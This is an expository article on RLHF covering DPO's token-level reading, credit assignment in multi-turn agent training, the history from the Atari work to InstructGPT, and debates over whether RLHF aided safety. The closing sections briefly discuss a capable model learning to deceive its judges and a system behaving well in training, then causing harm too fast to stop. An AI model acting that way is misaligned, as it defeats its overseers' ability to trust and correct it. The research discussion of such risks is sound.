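The DPO loss is the usual reward-model loss, with the policy's own probabilities in place of the reward model's scores. Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred response has become four times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected response half as likely. The log ratios are 1.39 and −0.69, so the difference in implied reward is 0.1 × 2.08 = 0.21. This gives the preferred response a 55% predicted chance of being chosen, and a loss of 0.59. Training lowers the loss by increasing the difference in implied reward. With a fixed set of pairs, DPO is much simpler to run than PPO.

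The derivation treats a response as one action. In "From r to Q*" (2024), Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO also has a token-level reading. The argument starts from the best policy for the token-level process with a KL penalty, which the *REAR* paper writes as

π*(a|s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β ).

V(s) is the value of the text so far, and Q(s, a) is the value of adding token a. Both include the cost of future KL penalties. Without discounting, this rearranges to

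β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s),

where s′ is the text after the new token. Adding this up over a response makes all the intermediate values cancel. What remains is the total reward minus the value of the prompt, which is the β log Z(x) that cancelled before. If the only reward comes at the end, each earlier token's log ratio shows how much that token changed the expected outcome. The row for λ = 0 in the film example measures credit in the same way.

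Rafailov and colleagues looked for such credit in a trained model. They changed the salary and the level of the position in a summary of a Reddit post about a job interview. The tokens with these errors got lower implied rewards, while the rest changed little, although the training data contained only verdicts on whole responses. The example was selected as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often DPO finds the right tokens. Verdicts on whole responses determine only the total reward, and many ways of dividing it among tokens fit the data equally well. The 2017 reward model had the same problem dividing reward among the steps of a clip.

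The token-level view has practical uses. The *REAR* score compares how likely a text is with and without the user's stated preference in the prompt. Because the score is a sum over tokens, it can rank unfinished responses, which lets a search drop weak beginnings early. An ordinary reward model, by contrast, is built to judge complete responses.

### Do early tokens deserve more weight?

In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO gives too little weight to the beginning of a response. An early mistake affects everything the model writes after it, but DPO's sum counts all tokens equally. To test this, they cut off 1,000 pairs of responses at various points, had a model complete them, and scored the results with a reward model. Completions of beginnings from preferred responses scored higher even when the cut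 came very early. The gap grew with the length of the beginning and then leveled off.

Their remedy is to cut the longer response in each training pair to the length of the shorter one. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares responses and the score corrects for length, this raised DPO's score from 12.9% to 24.7% with one base model and from 16.9% to 28.4% with another. For a Llama 3 model that had already been through instruction training, the corrected score rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the uncorrected score fell from 63.3% to 58.2%. Its score on Arena-Hard, another benchmark, fell from 36.3% to 29.1%.

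Xiao and colleagues prove that training on response beginnings of equal length leads to the same best policy, provided that the comparison includes the value of what would follow the cut. But the method leaves this value out because it is unknown. In their checks, the preferred response remained the better one after the cut in 91% to 98.5% of pairs. The risk that the cut reverses a preference is greater for tasks where the result depends on the ending, such as a proof whose last step is wrong.

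### What a single response leaves out

Treating a response as a single scored action removes much of what made Atari hard. Exploration is easier because a pretrained model's ordinary samples already include some good responses. An action has no consequences after the response ends. The algorithm also doesn't have to do credit assignment, which means working out how much each token contributed to the score, because it can reward every token equally and let the differences average out over many samples.

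The 2017 reward model scored every step, which made credit assignment easier than it is with a reward model that scores only whole responses.

The simplification also changes what counts as good behavior. Suppose a user asks for help with an article but doesn't say who it is for. The most useful reply may be to ask, but a labeler who sees only that reply may prefer a complete draft that guesses the audience. The benefit of asking appears a turn later, after the model has received its score.

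*CollabLLM* (2025), by Shirley Wu and colleagues, addresses this by having a second language model play the user. The system simulates several continuations of the conversation after each candidate reply and scores the reply by how well they turn out. In a study with 201 people, the trained model raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. Like *VinePPO*, the method estimates the value of a state by simulating what follows, but here what follows also depends on how the user responds. If the simulated user is more patient than real ones, the model will learn to ask too many questions.

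### Agents bring the environment back

An agent that searches the web or runs programs receives text it did not write. After each command, the outside system's output becomes part of the next state. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Alexander Golubev and colleagues, describes single-response tasks as a degenerate case of this process, in which the environment gives no feedback.

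The bandit calculation still works. The logarithm of the probability of a whole run is now

Σ log π(action | state) + Σ log P(next state | state, action).

The second sum describes the environment and does not depend on the policy's parameters, so its derivative is zero and only the agent's own tokens enter the update. *Search-R1* (2025), by Bowen Jin and colleagues, applies this to a model that calls a search engine while it reasons. The retrieved passages are part of the model's context, but training skips their tokens. The researchers found that skipping them made training more stable. They also found that GRPO, which drops the value function, learned faster than PPO but could become unstable.

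The same calculation would have been valid for an Atari game with one undiscounted score at the end, so the shared formula can't be used to judge how hard a task is. Longer runs make the training signal noisier. If an agent makes 50 tool calls and one wrong command ruins the result, a single score for the run makes all 50 calls less likely. Only comparison with many other runs can show which call was wrong.

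Several methods try to recover more precise credit:

- *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization* (2025), by Lang Feng and colleagues, looks for situations that occur in several runs of the same task, such as the same page of an online shop. It compares the actions taken there, in addition to comparing whole runs. This improved on GRPO by more than 12% in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and by more than 9% in WebShop, a simulated shopping site.
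- *SWEET-RL* (2025), by Yifei Zhou and colleagues, trains a critic to score each turn when an agent works with a simulated person on code or web design. During training, the critic can see information that the agent can't, such as the reference solution. Success and win rates were 6 percentage points higher than with other multi-turn methods.

Grouping works only if runs return to the same situation, which happens often in a small simulated shop and much less often in an open-ended conversation. The critic in *SWEET-RL* needs a known solution. Restarting from the middle, as in *VinePPO*, is harder when the model acts on a computer than when it only writes text. Text is easy to copy, but an agent that has changed files needs a saved copy of the whole system, and one that has sent an email cannot take it back.

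Exploration problems return as well. In *RAGEN* (2025), Zihan Wang and colleagues trained language-model agents on simple games, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Training often broke down in what they call the "Echo Trap": the agent repeats a few phrases in its reasoning, its rewards stop varying and the updates become erratic. When all the runs in a group earn the same reward, GRPO has no differences to learn from, and an Atari agent that never scores is stuck for the same reason. They also found that rewarding only the final result did little to develop the agents' reasoning over several turns.

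An agent can still improve substantially when each run receives only a single score. Golubev and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model to fix real software faults with a modified version of DAPO, which has no value function. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts had brought its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of such faults, to 20%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%. So although long runs make precise credit assignment more valuable, it isn't strictly necessary, at least when the starting model already succeeds fairly often.

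A program checked whether each of those repairs worked. Human judgment is harder to get for runs this long, because a labeler would have to follow dozens of commands and their results to compare two of them. A short excerpt from an agent's work, like the clips used in 2017, is easier to judge, but it may not show whether a command helped solve the task.

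## Did language-model RLHF depend on the Atari work?

OpenAI's language-model work built directly on the Atari experiments. But other researchers had applied reinforcement learning to text for years, and in 2019, at about the same time as OpenAI, a group in Germany trained summarizers using a learned model of human ratings. Researchers would probably have applied the method to language models without the Atari work, though perhaps later and in a different form.

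### The same people on both projects

Five researchers worked on at least one of the two Atari papers and at least one of the three language-model papers:

| | Atari and robots, 2017 | Atari with demonstrations, 2018 | Style and summaries, 2019 | Summaries, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dario Amodei | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
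| Jan Leike | Yes | Yes | | | Yes |
| Tom Brown | Yes | | Yes | | |
| Geoffrey Irving | | Yes | Yes | | |

Christiano writes in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that he planned from the start to move on to language models and hoped to finish a first version in early 2018. In mid-2017, Alec Radford helped him build a prototype with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, but the results were not promising enough to scale up. Irving also thought language was the most important area for the method, and in 2018 he started the team that produced the 2019 paper. Christiano later took over the team and led the 2020 summarization work. Some team members then began applying the results to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT.

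This is one participant's account, written years later, but the papers broadly support it. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they asked for comparisons "following" the 2017 paper, and Ouyang and colleagues traced RLHF to work on simulated robots and Atari games. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), however, cites two 2019 papers on summarization as the work it follows and mentions the game experiments only as related research.

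### A plan to leave games behind

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed extending the approach from games to tasks that have no score, from answering emails to running a business. They assumed that a network can learn accurately enough what a user wants, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They noted that the second assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may be as hard as finding it, unless the user also gets an explanation to check.

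Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling for results that are too long or too technical for a person to judge alone. People first train simpler assistants, then use them to judge a more capable system. If a system writes a fantasy novel, one assistant could summarize the plot while others check the grammar or follow how the characters develop. The researchers did not know whether the assistants' mistakes would grow from one level to the next.

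Parts of the plan fit the later language models well. The researchers suggested pretraining on existing text and video, and thought a system that had already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation might need much less feedback. They also proposed a reward model that takes a written instruction as input, as InstructGPT's does when it scores a response to a customer's request. They expected imitation of people to be at most a preliminary step, which is roughly the role of supervised fine-tuning in InstructGPT.

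They predicted less accurately how people would give feedback. They recommended labeling throughout training, but OpenAI stopped doing this for text after 2019. They also warned that the whole plan's success was "not guaranteed".

### Reinforcement learning on text before 2019

Researchers working on text had their own reasons to try reinforcement learning. In 2015, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues used it to train translation and summarization models on automatic scores. The translation score, BLEU, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. Automatic scores made reinforcement learning on text practical, but they required a reference for every training text and measured only resemblance to it.

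In 2017, Khanh Nguyen, Hal Daumé III and Jordan Boyd-Graber tested whether translation models could learn from noisy judgments by training them on BLEU scores distorted to imitate the errors of human raters. No person judged the translations. Work on chatbots came closer to using real preferences. Jaques and colleagues experimented with signs of approval in conversations, and Ziegler and colleagues also mention a 2019 project in which Yi and colleagues learned a reward from people but then used it for supervised training.

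In an early attempt to use real customers' ratings for translation, researchers trained a model on about 148,000 ratings of translated product titles, which an online shop had collected on a five-star scale. The model hardly improved. The same type of training had worked with simulated ratings, so the researchers suspected the customers' ratings were unreliable.

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler tested this under more controlled conditions. University students judged 800 translations of sentences from TED talks. Sixteen rated single translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen compared translations in pairs. The researchers trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons, then used each to improve a German-to-English translation model.

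The reward model trained on ratings raised the BLEU score from 27.0 to 28.1, and the one trained on comparisons raised it to 27.8. Training on human translations of TED talks could have added up to 7 points, so the ratings produced about a sixth of the possible gain. The study measured improvement only with automatic scores, so it does not show that readers would have preferred the new translations.

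Kreutzer and colleagues took their loss for comparisons from the 2017 paper, so their work was not fully independent of the Atari work. But their best result came from ratings, which they adjusted for how strict each rater was. Before this adjustment, raters agreed with each other about as often on ratings as on comparisons, and after it they agreed somewhat more often on ratings. These results weaken the argument for comparisons that OpenAI's researchers based on experience with their own labelers. The study was small, however, and its 800 ratings of single translations may contain more information than its 400 comparisons of the same translations in pairs.

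### A learned reward for summaries, without Atari

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, came closest to reaching OpenAI's method independently. They worked at the Technical University of Darmstadt, and three of them had already built a summarization system that learned from preferences. They did not cite the Atari paper, but they did cite Kreutzer and colleagues, so an indirect influence is possible.

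They began by showing how poorly ROUGE identifies good summaries. They used an existing dataset of 500 news articles with five summaries each, in which five people had rated every summary. More than half of the summaries ROUGE identified as good were not good according to the raters.

Böhm and colleagues then trained a reward model on the ratings. For the best version, they converted the ratings of each article's five summaries into ten pairs and averaged a Bradley–Terry loss over them. InstructGPT's ranking loss, published more than two years later, has the same basic form. The scores from Böhm and colleagues' model had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings, compared with about 0.3 for ROUGE.

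The learned reward also produced better summaries. One of their systems selected sentences from an article, and a separate network then rephrased them. When three people compared its summaries of 20 articles, the version trained on the learned reward received the higher rating for 75% of the articles and the version trained on ROUGE for 15%. In a second test, five people rated summaries of 30 articles, and these summaries consisted only of selected sentences. The new system averaged 2.52 out of 3, compared with 2.27 for the better of two earlier systems.

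The German system was much more limited than OpenAI's. Reinforcement learning trained it to select sentences, but did not train the network that wrote the new wording. In one version, the researchers also added a small, hand-set bonus for each of the article's first three sentences.

| | Kreutzer and colleagues, 2018 | Böhm and colleagues, 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | Ratings or comparisons of 800 translations | Ratings of 2,500 summaries | Up to 60,000 choices among four texts |
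| Reward model built on | No pretrained language model | BERT, with its weights frozen | GPT-2, with all weights trained |
| Reinforcement learning trained | A translation model | A sentence selector | GPT-2 |
| Main test | Automatic scores | People, on 20 and 30 articles | People, on 1,024 texts |

OpenAI's main additions were therefore scale and the use of reinforcement learning to train a language model to write. The 2020 summarization team then drew on both the OpenAI and the Darmstadt work.

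### What was everyone waiting for?

Both 2019 projects used newly available language models. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is pretrained to fill in missing words, so it gives a reward model a head start much as GPT-2 does. When Böhm and colleagues built the same kind of reward model with older text encoders, its correlation with human ratings was only 0.32 to 0.35, barely better than ROUGE's.

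Christiano's 2017 prototype failed because the available language models were too weak. He already had the comparison method, a plan to apply it to language, and a colleague who was an expert on language models. A similar project worked two years later with GPT-2, so a shortage of good pretrained models explains the delay better than a shortage of ideas about human feedback.

The Atari work probably still influenced what OpenAI attempted. Christiano recalls that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI with expensive human judgments was impractical. A backflip learned from 900 comparisons was good evidence against that view. The project also left OpenAI with people who believed in the method, had experience with it, and were ready to try it on GPT-2 almost immediately.

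Even after the first results on text, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) warned that real users' feedback may be too noisy to learn from. It also claimed that nobody had evaluated how reliable preferences were for summarization, which is too strong, since both OpenAI studies had measured agreement between labelers. The warning was reasonable, though, because OpenAI's paid and monitored labelers were very different from customers rating product titles.

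### Did the work make AI safer or just more profitable?

Many of the people who developed RLHF wanted to make future AI systems safe, but whether they helped is still disputed. Christiano defends the work as a first step toward methods for judging tasks that people can't judge alone, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. He argues that researchers could not make much progress on these harder problems until they had built the simple version and seen how it fails. Debate and recursive reward modeling also use many of the same components as RLHF.

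One objection is that RLHF mainly sped up commercial AI. In the comments on Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT increased investment in AI by about $10 billion and started a race between Google and Microsoft, which would leave less time to solve safety problems.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT became popular mostly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. As evidence, he cited the modest difference between text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained without reinforcement learning, and its successor text-davinci-003, trained with it.

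That comparison understates what human feedback contributed, because text-davinci-002 was also trained on labelers' ratings. InstructGPT's 73% win rate over supervised fine-tuning is more than modest, but it doesn't measure how many customers a product would gain or lose.

The two men's estimates are guesses that nobody can check, but they are closer than their arguments suggest. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that this was plausible. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought it forward by a few days.

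Christiano also argued that someone would have developed RLHF anyway. This reduces the blame for speeding up AI, but it reduces the credit for safety just as much. If other researchers would have built the same method two years later, the early work gave safety researchers two extra years at most, and its benefit depends on what they did with that time. Researchers could instead have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. Christiano concedes that he finds this objection the most compelling. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working with one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger.

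### Does RLHF leave the deeper problems unsolved?

A second objection is that RLHF makes AI systems look safer than they are. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, a summary of a 2023 survey led by Stephen Casper, quotes Christiano's description of RLHF as a "basic solution" and argues that the method still has many old problems, including disagreement between people about what they want and the risk that a capable model learns to deceive its judges. Casper and his colleagues recommend combining RLHF with other safety measures and ask companies to disclose how they use it, so that outsiders can check for these problems.

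Christiano agrees with much of this. He had long expected simple versions of the method to run into difficulties and thought they might be completely unworkable. One of his concerns is that a system could behave well throughout training and then cause harm too quickly for people to stop it. He disagrees that RLHF prevents researchers from finding such problems. Researchers can still train models without it, or let poorly informed judges train a model and have better-informed judges check the results. The 2024 study by Wen and colleagues exposed such a problem by checking people's judgments against known answers.

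The survey's point is still a fair criticism of companies that treat RLHF as sufficient. Christiano defends the method as a step toward something better, so his defense works only if people take the next steps. Some people have. In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed a chain of assistants that would let people supervise systems far more capable than themselves. OpenAI's 2024 model that points out errors in code is a simple form of that idea, but it is still a long way from the full proposal.

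### How much can one success show?

People often cite the path from Atari to InstructGPT as a reason to study safety methods on simple systems before powerful ones exist. The example shows that such research can be useful, but not how often, because people remember the method that worked and rarely hear about the others.

In their 2018 plan, Leike and colleagues discussed six alternatives to their own approach, including debate, imitation of expert reasoning, and a formal game in which a person and a machine work out the person's goals together. None has had success comparable to InstructGPT's, though imitation is a partial exception. An early failure of RLHF itself is also easy to miss, because the 2017 LSTM prototype appears in a 2023 forum post but not in the papers that made the method famous. Anyone judging RLHF by that prototype would have concluded that it did not carry over to language.

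This case is also unusual because the researchers who had worked on Atari moved to language models themselves and could replace any parts of the method that did not fit. A group that only publishes its results on a simple system, and leaves others to adapt them, may have a much lower chance of success.
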